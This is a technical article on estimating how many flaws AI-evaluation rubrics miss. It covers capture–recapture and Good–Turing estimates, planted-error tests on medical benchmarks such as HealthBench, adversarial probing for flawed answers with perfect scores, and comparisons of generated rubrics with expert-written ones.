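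Two humans may also differ more than two models do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), the models listed similar limitations for cancer research papers, while the experts generally listed different, complementary ones. It is probably safest to use people who trained in different places but give them identical instructions, so that each looks for every type of flaw.

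### Flaws that are harder to find

Capture–recapture also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each expert finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each lists 50 flaws, and about 41 are on both lists. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 2,500/41, or 61. Between them the experts have found 59, so the estimate implies that only two flaws are left when there are 41.

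Flaws can be harder to find in a response that has many of them. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on code with known security flaws. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, found 91% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 39% in files with nine. If both experts slow down or give up in the same way on the worst responses, they will both miss flaws there, and the estimate will be too low.

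Separating easy flaws from hard ones reduces the problem. Briand's group describe simulations by Vander Wiel and Votta in which estimates improved when the researchers grouped defects by how easy they were to find. Splitting the 80 flaws into caught and uncaught does something similar, which is why the two estimates add up to 114 while the pooled estimate is 99. But some uncaught flaws are surely harder to find than others, and this variation probably makes even 56 too low.

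The extreme case is a flaw that neither expert could have found. If neither knows that aspirin is dangerous for children, neither will list "recommends aspirin" as a flaw, however carefully they read, so no estimate calculated from their two lists can include it.

Tests on documents with known defects show the same bias. Briand and colleagues compared six estimators using NASA professionals' inspections of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimators generally underestimated the number of defects, and none was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, the best estimator had a median error of −27%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimates to assumptions that inspections don't fully meet.

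For four or five inspectors, Briand's team recommend the jackknife, an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. With only two experts, its simplest form adds half the number of flaws that only one expert listed. In the example, this gives 65 caught and 40 uncaught flaws, or 38% uncaught. Chapman's formula gives 49% for the same data, and data from two experts are not enough to choose between the two estimates. Anyone who plans to rely on such an estimate should recruit at least four experts.

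### Bad matches and entries that aren't flaws

Someone has to match the entries on the two lists that describe the same flaw. If A writes "dose too high for a toddler" and B writes "ignores the child's weight", the matcher might count one flaw as two. Each missed match shrinks the overlap and raises the estimated total. If the experts shared six uncaught flaws but the matcher recognized only four, the estimate would be 56 instead of 40. Matching two different flaws by mistake enlarges the overlap and lowers the estimate.

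Entries that aren't real flaws also inflate the estimated total, because they lengthen one list but rarely match anything on the other. If a fifth of the entries on each list were mistaken, and none of the mistakes matched, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be 1/(0.8 × 0.8), or about 1.56, times what it should be.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. They used a text search to find links between files in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then estimated the total number of links by combining the results with a complete index. About 18% of the search's matches were false, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true total. The 95% interval was 90,654 to 91,930, but the true total was 74,660. Long lists make the interval narrow, but they don't correct the error caused by false entries.

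This matters especially for the uncaught flaws. Of the 28 in the example, 24 are on only one list. These 24 might be real flaws that are hard to notice, but some might be matters of taste. Suppose a review removes 10 of them, six from A's list and four from B's. The estimated number of uncaught flaws then falls from 56 to about 28, and the uncaught share falls from 49% to 32%, which is below the 35% we started with.

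The review should therefore come before the calculation, but the calculation should exclude flaws that an expert adds after reading a colleague's list. Those additions would increase the overlap without being evidence of what that expert would have found alone.

### Estimating unseen kinds of flaw

Capture–recapture estimates how many flaws the experts missed in the responses they read. A rubric's author might also want to know whether reading more responses would reveal new *kinds* of flaw. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next flaw found will be of a new kind, called the missing mass, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of flaws found. If the 80 flaws fall into 30 kinds, and 12 of these turned up exactly once, the estimate is 12/80, or 15%.

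The estimate can be a rough guide when the sample is small. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) notes that its bias is at most $1/n$, or about one percentage point for 80 flaws, but also cites a result that puts its worst-case error at roughly 9 points for the same sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee that holds for any distribution. For 80 flaws, it places the estimate within 58 points of the truth with 95% confidence, which is practically useless.

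A related estimate, Chao1, uses the number of kinds seen once ($f_1$) and twice ($f_2$) to estimate the total number of kinds:

$$\hat K = K_{\text{seen}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

If 6 of the 30 kinds turned up twice, Chao1 gives 30 + 144/12, or 42 kinds. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) used both estimates to test whether a catalog of security flaws was nearly complete. It required a missing mass below 5% and a Chao1 estimate of less than one unseen category. A rubric's author could use the same rule to decide when to stop reading new responses.

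Both estimates depend on how finely someone sorts the flaws into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that leaving paraphrases unmerged inflates the number of kinds seen only once, and therefore the missing mass. In the example, if 6 of the 12 kinds seen once were rewordings of more common ones, merging them would lower the missing mass from 15% to 7.5%.

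## Planting known errors to see whether the score moves

The methods so far depend on an expert noticing each flaw. An experimenter can avoid this by planting a known flaw. For example, replacing the safe painkiller with aspirin in the ear-infection answer should lower the rubric score. If it doesn't, either no criterion covers the error or the grader missed it.

Researchers first used planted flaws to test graders, and later to test rubrics. In 2024, Doddapaneni and colleagues built a test called FBI by planting flaws in good answers. According to Farrow and colleagues, the language models acting as judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

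### Wins, ties and losses

1. Take a response to the prompt.
2. Insert one error and leave everything else alone, without looking at the rubric.
3. Grade both versions separately, with the same rubric and the same grader.
4. Record a win if the original scores higher, a tie if the scores are equal, and a loss if the altered version scores higher.

The second step has to be blind because someone who knows the criteria will tend to write errors that contradict one of them. In a study by Chen and colleagues (2026), which Farrow and colleagues name as their most direct predecessor, a model introduced errors that contradicted the rubric under test. That design can show whether the existing criteria work, but it cannot reveal a missing criterion because every planted error is covered by an existing one.

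The usual summary is the *paired AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of wins plus half the share of ties:

$$A = W + \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

A value of 1 means the original always scores higher, and 0.5 is what coin flips would give. Since the shares of wins, ties and losses add up to 1, the formula is the same as

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(W - L)$$

which shows why a test full of ties lands near 0.5. If 90% of pairs tie, $A$ has to lie between 0.45 and 0.55, whatever happens in the other 10%.

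The same value can therefore describe very different rubrics. A rubric that catches 10 errors in 100 and ties on the rest has a paired AUROC of 0.55, and so does one with 55 wins and 45 losses. The first is reliable on a few errors, but the second is mostly noise. A report should give the shares of wins, ties and losses as well as the AUROC.

The difference $W - L$, or net win rate, is a rough estimate of the coverage rate for the planted errors. Subtracting losses cancels the grader noise if every caught error produces a win and the noise produces equal numbers of wins and losses among the uncaught errors. In practice, graders overlook some errors that a criterion addresses, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

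### Thirteen kinds of medical error

Farrow and colleagues applied this design to three medical benchmarks: HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, which draws on real cases from the internet. They compiled 13 types of error from the literature on medical AI and revised the list with a panel of clinicians. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two other models then judged which error types could apply to each answer, since an answer that mentions no drug cannot have a dosage error. The researchers used an error type only if both models agreed that it could apply.

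Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, inserted the errors. A program checked that each edit stayed small. A dosage error, for example, could replace at most six tokens (words or pieces of words), while an invented study could add up to two sentences. A judge model then checked that the answer contained exactly one error of the intended type, that the error could affect diagnosis or management, and that the text still read smoothly. The researchers retried a failed edit once and discarded it if it failed again.

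The clinical review described earlier suggests that most of these errors matter. Clinicians judged that the error could change diagnosis or management in 87% of reviews of the nine types that state something wrong or remove something necessary, and in 65% of reviews of the other four types, which mostly add claims or false confidence.

Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Win | Tie | Loss | Paired AUROC |
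|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The net win rates are about 20%, 9% and 3%. HealthBench Professional's rate is barely above chance, and its rubrics are much shorter, averaging 2.16 criteria per question compared with 11.45 for HealthBench. Farrow and colleagues think the short rubrics probably contribute to the ties, because a rubric with fewer criteria is less likely to mention the altered fact.

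A longer rubric alone doesn't seem to help much, though. Within HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but the original won some of the additional untied pairs and lost others. For questions with the fewest criteria (2 to 6), the AUROC was 0.573, and the original won 88% of the pairs that didn't tie. For questions with the most (16 to 31), the AUROC was 0.597, and the original won only 68%. Comparing HealthBench with HealthBench Professional doesn't isolate the effect of rubric length, because the two also differ in their tasks and grader.

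The type of error mattered much more. The table shows the results for HealthBench. Its last column gives the share of altered answers for which no question-specific criterion was about the altered content, according to a majority vote of three models.

| Error | Win | Tie | Loss | AUROC | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (tells a patient who needs care to wait) | 73% | 24% | 4% | 0.846 | 24% |
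| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 61% | 34% | 6% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 57% | 39% | 5% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Over-triage (urges needless emergency care) | 47% | 42% | 12% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omission of a critical step | 34% | 56% | 11% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31% | 56% | 13% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralization | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.552 | 64% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 20% | 69% | 12% | 0.541 | 72% |
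| Overconfidence | 18% | 73% | 10% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 19% | 67% | 14% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold or target | 16% | 72% | 12% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Fabricated evidence | 19% | 66% | 16% | 0.516 | 95% |

The thirteenth type, failing to ask for needed information, had only six pairs on HealthBench, too few to interpret. The original won a majority of pairs for only three types. The types ranked similarly on LiveMedBench, so the ranking probably isn't specific to one set of rubrics.

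The most worrying results are for wrong doses and wrong thresholds. In all 18 judgments of each type, clinical reviewers said the error could change the patient's care, yet the rubrics distinguished answers with these errors from the originals barely better than chance. A criterion can catch a wrong threshold only if it names the exact number that the answer gets wrong.

### Specific criteria and knowledgeable graders

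A second experiment in the same study varied the rubrics and kept the errors fixed. MedHallu is a set of medical questions that each come with a correct answer and a plausible false one. Farrow and colleagues graded 490 such pairs with three kinds of rubric and three grader models:

| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generic rubric for all questions (12 criteria) | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
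| OpenRubrics (about 8 general criteria per question) | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub (about 29 specific criteria per question) | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

The values are paired AUROCs. With the generic rubric, results depend on the grader, most clearly on the hardest questions. The weakest grader's AUROC on those questions was 0.397, which means it scored the false answer above the correct one more often than the reverse. The choice of grader matters much less with specific criteria.

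The test mentioned earlier removed the fact-checking criteria from RubricHub's rubrics for the 195 hardest questions. This lowered the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.662. Wins fell from 77% to 47% of pairs and losses from 19% to 14%, as many more pairs tied.

This is good evidence that fact-checking criteria matter, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. They made up 79% of the criteria, so removing them left only about 6 of 29 per question. With so few criteria, the two answers would tie more often whichever criteria remained. Removing the same number at random would have been a useful control. A separate comparison partly makes up for the lack of one. Among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, the fact-checking ones were about twice as likely as the others to distinguish the answers.

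The RubricHub results also make rubrics look better than they usually would, because the model that wrote them could see most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. Most rubric writers have no such source. A ready-made model that only checks whether the abstract supports an answer did about as well as the rubrics.

### Why a pair ties

A tie can occur even when the rubric has a criterion that addresses the planted error. The grader may give both versions the same verdict on that criterion, or the original may already fail it, so the error can't lower the score. The second case can be common with demanding rubrics. On the hardest MedHallu questions, both answers failed the same 73% of the fact-checking criteria.

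#### Regrading

Regrading the same pairs shows how much depends on the grader. Farrow and colleagues gave 2,039 HealthBench pairs to three models:

| Grader | Win | Tie | Loss | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.608 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 0.656 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 0.619 |

Ties were the most common result for every grader, but all three agreed on only 37.7% of the pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable, because changing the verdict on one criterion usually turns a tie into a win or a loss. GLM 5.2 had the fewest ties and about twice as many losses as the others, so many of its wins and losses were probably noise.

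Gemini 3.1 Pro is more informative, with a net win rate of 31% against 21.5% for GPT-4.1, and slightly fewer losses. Roughly a tenth of the errors therefore seem to have gone unpenalized because of GPT-4.1 rather than the rubric. The difference was largest for unsupported additional diagnoses, where the AUROC was 0.512 with GPT-4.1 and 0.780 with Gemini, although there were only 41 such pairs.

The graders agreed more often on question-specific criteria (88% to 91% of verdicts) than on the criteria that HealthBench reuses across questions (71% to 82%).

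When GPT-4.1 graded a separate set of 1,921 pairs twice, it gave the same result for 86.9% of them, and the AUROC moved only from 0.594 to 0.598. Repeating a grading run can show that an average is stable, but a grader that lacks a piece of medical knowledge will usually lack it both times.

#### Labeling the criteria

Checking whether any criterion concerns the content altered by each planted error is a more direct way to separate the causes. Three models labeled 14,374 pairs of a question-specific HealthBench criterion and an altered answer, and a majority labeled the criterion relevant in 8.1% of them. For 66% of the altered answers, no question-specific criterion was relevant.

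Comparing these labels with the scores suggests that ties have different causes for different errors. For wrong thresholds, 88% of altered answers had no relevant criterion, and the net win rate was about 4%, so missing criteria explain most of the failure. For omissions, only 35% had no relevant criterion, but the net win rate was still just 23%. In many of those pairs a criterion on the right subject existed and the score still didn't fall. (The labels and the scores cover slightly different sets of pairs, so small differences mean little.)

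The grader may not be at fault, because the labels are looser than the repair test described earlier. A criterion counted as relevant to a dosage error if it referred to the drug, so "Recommends ibuprofen" would qualify even though changing the dose doesn't change its verdict. At least one criterion was labeled relevant for 34% of altered answers, which therefore probably overestimates the share of errors that the question-specific criteria would catch with a perfect grader.

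Anyone who wants a coverage rate from a planted-error test should sort the tied pairs by hand:

1. Apply the repair test to each criterion. If no verdict ought to differ between the two versions, a criterion is missing.
2. If one ought to differ, look at the original's verdict. If the original already failed that criterion, the pair says nothing about the grader, and the error counts as covered.
3. If the original passed and the altered version passed too, the grader made a mistake.

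Wins need a similar check, since some come from a random change in the verdict on an unrelated criterion. Grading each unaltered answer twice shows how often the score moves by chance.

#### Adding the missing criterion

Another check is to add a criterion for the planted error and grade again. If the score now falls, the grader could catch the error but had not been told to look for it. Farrow and colleagues tried a version of this, with one criterion per error type, such as recommending the right treatment at the wrong dose. GPT-4.1 marked 86% of over-triage errors and 62% of treatment errors, but only 31% of dosage errors and 17% of threshold errors. These criteria describe a type of mistake without giving the correct figure, so the grader still has to supply it.

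The best result, 91% for fabricated evidence, was misleading. When the researchers replaced 30 of the invented studies with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still labeled 29 of the real ones fabricated, sometimes because it treated the publication date as being in the future. It also rejected 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. So the criterion that lowered the scores of answers with invented studies would also have lowered the scores of many answers with real ones. A planted-error test can't detect this problem unless it also includes correct answers that resemble the flawed ones.

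#### Looking up the facts

The researchers also tested whether GPT-4.1 could catch the errors using a search engine. They took 380 HealthBench pairs on which the two versions had tied, excluding pairs where the error only removed text. The model split each answer into claims, turned each claim into a search query, and judged whether the results supported the claim.

The search picked out the planted error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of the altered answers and found 87.5% of those claims unsupported. It therefore caught about 78% of errors that had not lowered the answer's rubric score. But in 55.3% of cases, it also flagged the corresponding text in the original answer. Some of these flags may be right, since nobody had verified the originals. The 22-point difference between the two rates is better evidence of what the search adds than the 78% alone.

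### Searching for a bad answer with a perfect score

Planting errors from a list only tests for errors on the list. Another approach is to have a model read the rubric and write a bad answer that meets every criterion. Here the model has to see the criteria, because the aim is to find gaps in them.

Rubricon, the system by Tkachenko and colleagues, uses deliberately poor answers to test whether the score moves, in a step called negative probing. A model first identifies the least that each criterion requires and which qualities no criterion tests. It then writes a plausible answer that does the minimum on the tested qualities and is as bad as possible on the others.

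The model that turns the reviewer's list of defects into new criteria discards any defect that matters only for the answer being reviewed. It checks whether an answer could meet the new criterion and still be wrong on the main question, and whether a correct answer could fail it by using a different approach. It also avoids requiring specific figures or citations that can't be derived from the prompt or common knowledge, because a grader that only checks whether they are present would reward invented ones.

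After completeness probing, which repeats the process with an answer meant to be excellent, the system removes any criterion that a weaker model's sample answers pass more often than a stronger model's by over 10 percentage points. It also removes a criterion if a model judges that an evasive answer could satisfy it.

Negative probing, which uses deliberately bad answers, accounted for 0.026 of the 0.033 that the two kinds of probing added to the rank correlation with expert-written rubrics. Pruning then cut the average rubric to 26.7 criteria and brought the correlation to 0.408. Comparing the rubric with the prompt's explicit requirements added less than one criterion on average and left the correlation unchanged. These results support using answers as well as the prompt to find gaps in the rubric.

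However, Rubricon relies on the model that writes the bad answer to confirm that it meets every criterion. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe, adds checks at both ends. In each round, an attacker writes a response $y$ and names its defect. The attack succeeds only if

$$s(x, y; R) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad q = 1$$

where $s$ is the score of $y$ on prompt $x$ under the current rubric $R$, and $q$ is 1 if a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then proposes a new rubric $R'$, which the system accepts only if

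$$s(x, y; R') < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad b = 1$$

where $b$ is 1 if a reviewer confirms that the new criteria detect the defect and preserve the valid old ones. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In one of the paper's illustrations, an answer says that Paris is the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until a repair adds the missing check.

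Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They gave half credit for ties, so their accuracy is equivalent to a paired AUROC. It rose from 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt to 77.1% after the attacks and repairs. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote a response that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect and no judge checked it. Confirmed examples of bad answers with perfect scores apparently improve a rubric much more than a model's opinion of what the rubric lacks.

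The rubrics hardly grew. On one benchmark, the average rose from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so most repairs must have sharpened or replaced existing criteria. This fits the HealthBench finding that more criteria don't necessarily make a rubric better at separating good answers from bad ones.

Accuracy leveled off in later rounds, which Yang and colleagues interpret as convergence. But attacks can fail either because the rubric is nearly complete or because the attacker can't find the remaining gaps. In the main experiment, the same model wrote the first rubric, attacked it, judged the defects and made the repairs. If that model can't recognize a danger, it can neither plan nor confirm an attack that uses it.

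Neither method gives a coverage rate. A successful attack proves that a flawed answer with a perfect score exists, but doesn't show how often a model would write one. The planted-error test gives a rate, but only for the errors someone chose to plant.

### How the choice of errors affects the result

Audio descriptions of university lectures tell blind and low-vision students what is on the screen. Psychias and Gao (2026), in *AD4EDU*, compiled a standard of 45 rules for these descriptions and built 250 pairs that differ in one of six categories of rule, such as length, terminology or faithfulness to the slide. A GPT-5.5 judge using a compressed version of the standard gave the two descriptions different overall scores in 72% of the pairs, and scored the compliant description higher in 88.3% of those. This gives a paired AUROC of about 0.78.

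This is far better than the 0.60 on HealthBench, but the planted defects come from the same categories that the judge scores. Psychias and Gao therefore call their accuracy figures an upper bound. The test mostly measures whether the judge can apply the rules and can't show whether the rules leave anything out. The rules do seem to omit something or get something wrong, because descriptions that followed them did not necessarily suit the four blind and low-vision people who rated them, especially in length.

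Farrow and colleagues chose their errors without consulting the rubrics, but their overall figure depends on the mix of error types. Fabricated evidence accounts for 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs and under-triage for 55. If the 12 types in the table counted equally, the average AUROC would be 0.62. Leaving out the four types on which clinicians often disagreed would raise it to 0.65. These changes are modest, but a test limited to under-triage and treatment errors would give about 0.8, and one limited to doses and thresholds would give about 0.53.

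The natural solution is to weight each error type by its share of the flaws that experts list in real answers. Suppose 60% of a model's real flaws are omissions, 20% are wrong treatments and 20% are wrong doses. The net win rates on HealthBench are 23%, 55% and 8%, which gives a weighted rate of about 26%. If wrong treatments made up 60% and the other two types 20% each, the weighted rate would be about 39%. The experts' list will underrepresent flaws that are hard to notice, but it is a better estimate of how common each type is than the number of pairs an automated pipeline produced.

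Weighting by type doesn't correct for differences between planted and natural errors of the same type. When a model makes a wrong diagnosis on its own, the mistake tends to spread to the tests, treatment and warning signs it recommends, and the answer can lose points for each of these. A planted wrong diagnosis may be confined to a few sentences, so the test probably understates how often such mistakes lose points. Planted and natural errors in a single number should be much more alike.

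Which model inserted the errors made little difference on HealthBench, where the AUROC stayed between 0.599 and 0.611 across three models. The model that wrote the original answers mattered more. The AUROC was 0.608 for answers by o3 and 0.664 for answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, an older medical model that scores only 0.19 on HealthBench. Length explains part of this gap, since OpenBioLLM-70B's answers were less than half as long as o3's and planted errors went undetected more often in longer answers. A rubric tested on a weak model's answers could therefore look more complete than it will be for a stronger model.

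## Comparing the criteria with what independent experts would ask for

Planting errors requires responses, a grader and someone to choose the errors. A rubric's author can also look for gaps with only the prompt and the rubric, by asking other experts what a grader should check and comparing their answers with the criteria. This takes less work and can be done before a model has written anything. But the author will find a gap this way only if one of those experts thinks of what is missing.

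### Rating the criteria that are already there

Researchers in educational and psychological testing have long asked experts to review test items. In 1975, the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to score such reviews. Each member of a panel decides whether an item is essential, and the item's content validity ratio is

$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

where $N$ is the size of the panel and $n_e$ is the number of members who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. The average over all the items gives a figure for the whole test.

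Suppose five pediatricians rate the ear-infection rubric. All five call the warning signs and the penalty for leftover antibiotics essential, so each gets a ratio of 1. Four call the pain medicine and the explanation about antibiotics essential (0.6 each), and two call avoiding jargon essential (−0.2). The average is 0.6. If the author deletes the pain-medicine criterion, the average stays at 0.6. Deleting the jargon criterion instead raises it to 0.8, and a rubric with only the warning-signs criterion would average 1. The rubric has no criterion about aspirin, and the panel's ratings don't reflect that omission because the panel rates only the criteria that are there.

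The educational psychologist Samuel Messick called this kind of gap *construct underrepresentation*, meaning that a test leaves out important parts of what it is supposed to measure. He distinguished it from construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores partly reflect something else, such as reading speed in a math test. Lawshe's ratio can help find irrelevant items. To find underrepresentation, test designers need a list, made independently of the items, of what the test should cover. They often write this list before the items, as a table that gives each topic a share of the test.

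### Comparing the rubric with a list of objectives

In the October 2026 revision of their study, Aich and colleagues adapted both ideas for AI rubrics, replacing human experts with the GPT-5.5 personas described earlier. For each task, a model wrote five one-line profiles using only the task, not the rubric. The panel for a review of how paramedics handled suspected heart attacks had a medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. The profiles vary, but the same model answers for all five, so its answers may well have the same omissions.

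To measure how well a rubric's content matches the task, the researchers calculated its *representativeness*:

$$R = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(W \,\|\, A)$$

Here $W$ is how importance is distributed over the task's objectives, and $A$ is how the rubric distributes its weight over them. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(W\|A) = \tfrac12\sum_i W_i\log_2\frac{W_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i A_i\log_2\frac{A_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{W_i + A_i}{2}$$

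With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

Representativeness differs from the share of the task that a rubric covers. If a task has two equally important objectives and the rubric ignores one of them, then $W$ is (0.5, 0.5), $A$ is (1, 0) and $M$ is (0.75, 0.25). The two sums are about 0.208 and 0.415, so the divergence is 0.311 and the representativeness is 0.69, although the rubric covers only half of the task. The table gives more cases, assuming that the rubric weights the objectives it addresses in proportion to their importance.

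| Share of importance the rubric addresses | Representativeness |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

A rubric can also lose representativeness without omitting anything. If two objectives are equally important and a rubric addresses both but gives one 90% of the weight, it scores 0.85, almost the same as a rubric that ignores a quarter of the task. The score alone doesn't show whether a rubric left something out or weighted its criteria badly.

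The bigger problem is where the list of objectives comes from. The positive criteria in the ear-infection rubric put 35% of their weight on warning signs, 30% on pain relief, 25% on antibiotics and 10% on plain language. If a panel named the same four objectives and gave them the same importance, the representativeness would be 1. The answer that recommends aspirin would still get full marks under the rubric, because it does address pain relief.

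### Deleting criteria to see which measures change

To test measures like these, Aich and colleagues deliberately introduced defects into 60 expert-written rubrics, some for professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval and some for command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They tested eight types of defect one at a time, altering about half of the criteria in every rubric. For 15 of the tasks, they also made versions with about a quarter and about three-quarters of the criteria altered, for a total of 720 corrupted rubrics. They then compared 17 measurements before and after the alterations.

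The defects come from a taxonomy of the ways a rubric can fail. Three of them make grading unreliable: subjective language with nothing to anchor it, fact-checking requirements with no reference or procedure to follow, and several requirements bundled into one criterion. The other six concern content. A rubric can lack a criterion for something the prompt requires, set stricter requirements than the prompt does, score the same behavior twice, grade the wrong objective, give full marks for surface features such as length, or let points for minor matters make up for failing the main task. The researchers tested this last defect, bad weighting, in a separate experiment.

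The table shows how three of the measurements responded to six of the defects. The values are changes in units of their own standard deviation (Cohen's *d* for paired data), and a dash means no statistically significant change.

| What the researchers did to half the criteria | Average CVR | Representativeness | Number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | – | −0.38 | −2.30 |
| Made them reward surface features | −2.83 | −0.38 | – |
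| Made them too strict | −2.04 | −0.38 | – |
| Made them grade the wrong objective | −1.85 | – | – |
| Merged them | – | – | −2.47 |
| Duplicated them | – | – | +2.30 |

Deleting half the criteria, about seven per rubric, did not significantly change the average content validity ratio. As the ear-infection example suggests, the remaining criteria were as good as before. The number of criteria fell, but this reveals a gap only to someone who can compare the rubric with the intact version, and an author checking a new rubric for gaps has no intact version.

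That leaves representativeness, which responded only weakly to the deletions. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, a *d* of −0.38 means that representativeness fell in about 65% of the rubrics and rose in the rest, even though each had lost half its criteria. It also fell by as much when the researchers deleted nothing and only made criteria too strict or easy to game. The rubric writers had already thought of all the deleted criteria, and a panel should notice that one of these is missing more easily than a criterion that nobody had thought of.

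The paper's section on a blind spot in these measurements concerns weights, not missing criteria. The researchers moved weight from essential criteria to inessential ones without changing any wording. Of the 17 measurements, only representativeness responded, falling by only about 0.04 for every half of the total weight moved. Separate statistics designed for weights detected the change easily. Missing criteria have no comparable statistic, since the measurements that responded to them were representativeness and counts of criteria.

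Averaging over criteria can give a worse rubric a higher score. Merging pairs of criteria into compound ones raised the average weighted relevance by 1.5 standard deviations, because each merged criterion touched on more of the task. A rubric generator optimized for such an average would tend to produce fewer, larger criteria.

#### When people look for missing criteria

The taxonomy first appeared in *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, for which three human experts labeled defects in 85 rubrics from five sources. They agreed fairly well on missing criteria, with 87% pairwise agreement and a κ of 0.69. They found a missing criterion in 47% of the human-written rubrics and 37% of the model-written ones. These percentages imply groups of only 19 and 30 rubrics, so the difference means little.

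Qi and colleagues also tried to automate the labels. GPT-5.2 detected missing criteria with an F1 of 0.69 against the experts' labels. F1 combines the share of flagged rubrics that have the defect with the share of defective rubrics that are flagged. Three statistical signals, such as how often graders using the same rubric agree, scored 0.57 to 0.59. If about 41% of rubrics lack a criterion, as in the labeled sample, flagging every rubric would give an F1 of 0.58. The signals therefore seem almost useless for this purpose, and GPT-5.2 was only somewhat better.

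These labels cover only requirements that the prompt implies. If a rubric mentions such a requirement only vaguely, the label doesn't apply, and the defect counts as subjective language instead.

### Comparing generated rubrics with human ones

A more direct test of a rubric is to have people write their own for the same prompt and count how many of their criteria it contains. *RubricBench*, from March 2026, does this for rubrics written by language models. It has 1,147 prompts, each with two responses and a label showing which one people preferred. The prompts and responses come from existing benchmarks and cover chat, coding, science and math, instruction following, and safety.

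Nine annotators wrote the human rubrics. Two people worked independently on each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged their drafts, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. Most of the resulting rubrics have 4 to 6 criteria. The measure of interest is *rubric recall*:

$$\text{Rubric recall} = \frac{H}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of criteria in the human rubric and $H$ is the number that at least one generated criterion matches. A model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, does the matching, and it counts two criteria as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. A generated criterion such as "Gives good safety advice" would be too vague to match "Names warning signs that call for a doctor the same day".

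*RubricBench* compares five published methods for generating rubrics:

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Rubric recall | Generated criteria with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

Even the best method, CheckEval, missed almost half of the human criteria, although its rubrics were about three times as long as the human ones and it starts from general criteria that people chose.

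The strict rule probably makes these figures too low. If a generated rubric splits the warning signs into separate criteria such as "Mentions swelling behind the ear" and "Mentions a high fever", none of them accepts the same answers as the human criterion, which then counts as missed even if together they cover it completely. Human experts also agreed with the model's matching on only 79% of a sample of 200 generated criteria. With roughly 30% of criteria matching, chance alone would produce 58% agreement, so κ may be only about 0.5.

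*RubricBench* calls the last column of the table the hallucination rate, which is misleading because it counts any generated criterion with no equivalent in the human rubric, even a good one that the annotators left out. If a model added "Does not recommend aspirin" and the annotators hadn't thought of it, the model's hallucination rate would rise even though its rubric was more complete. In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was. It gave 17.9% of model-written criteria and 10.1% of human ones the lowest rating, which is for irrelevant or invented requirements. Many of the unmatched criteria are probably reasonable.

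### How much the missing criteria matter

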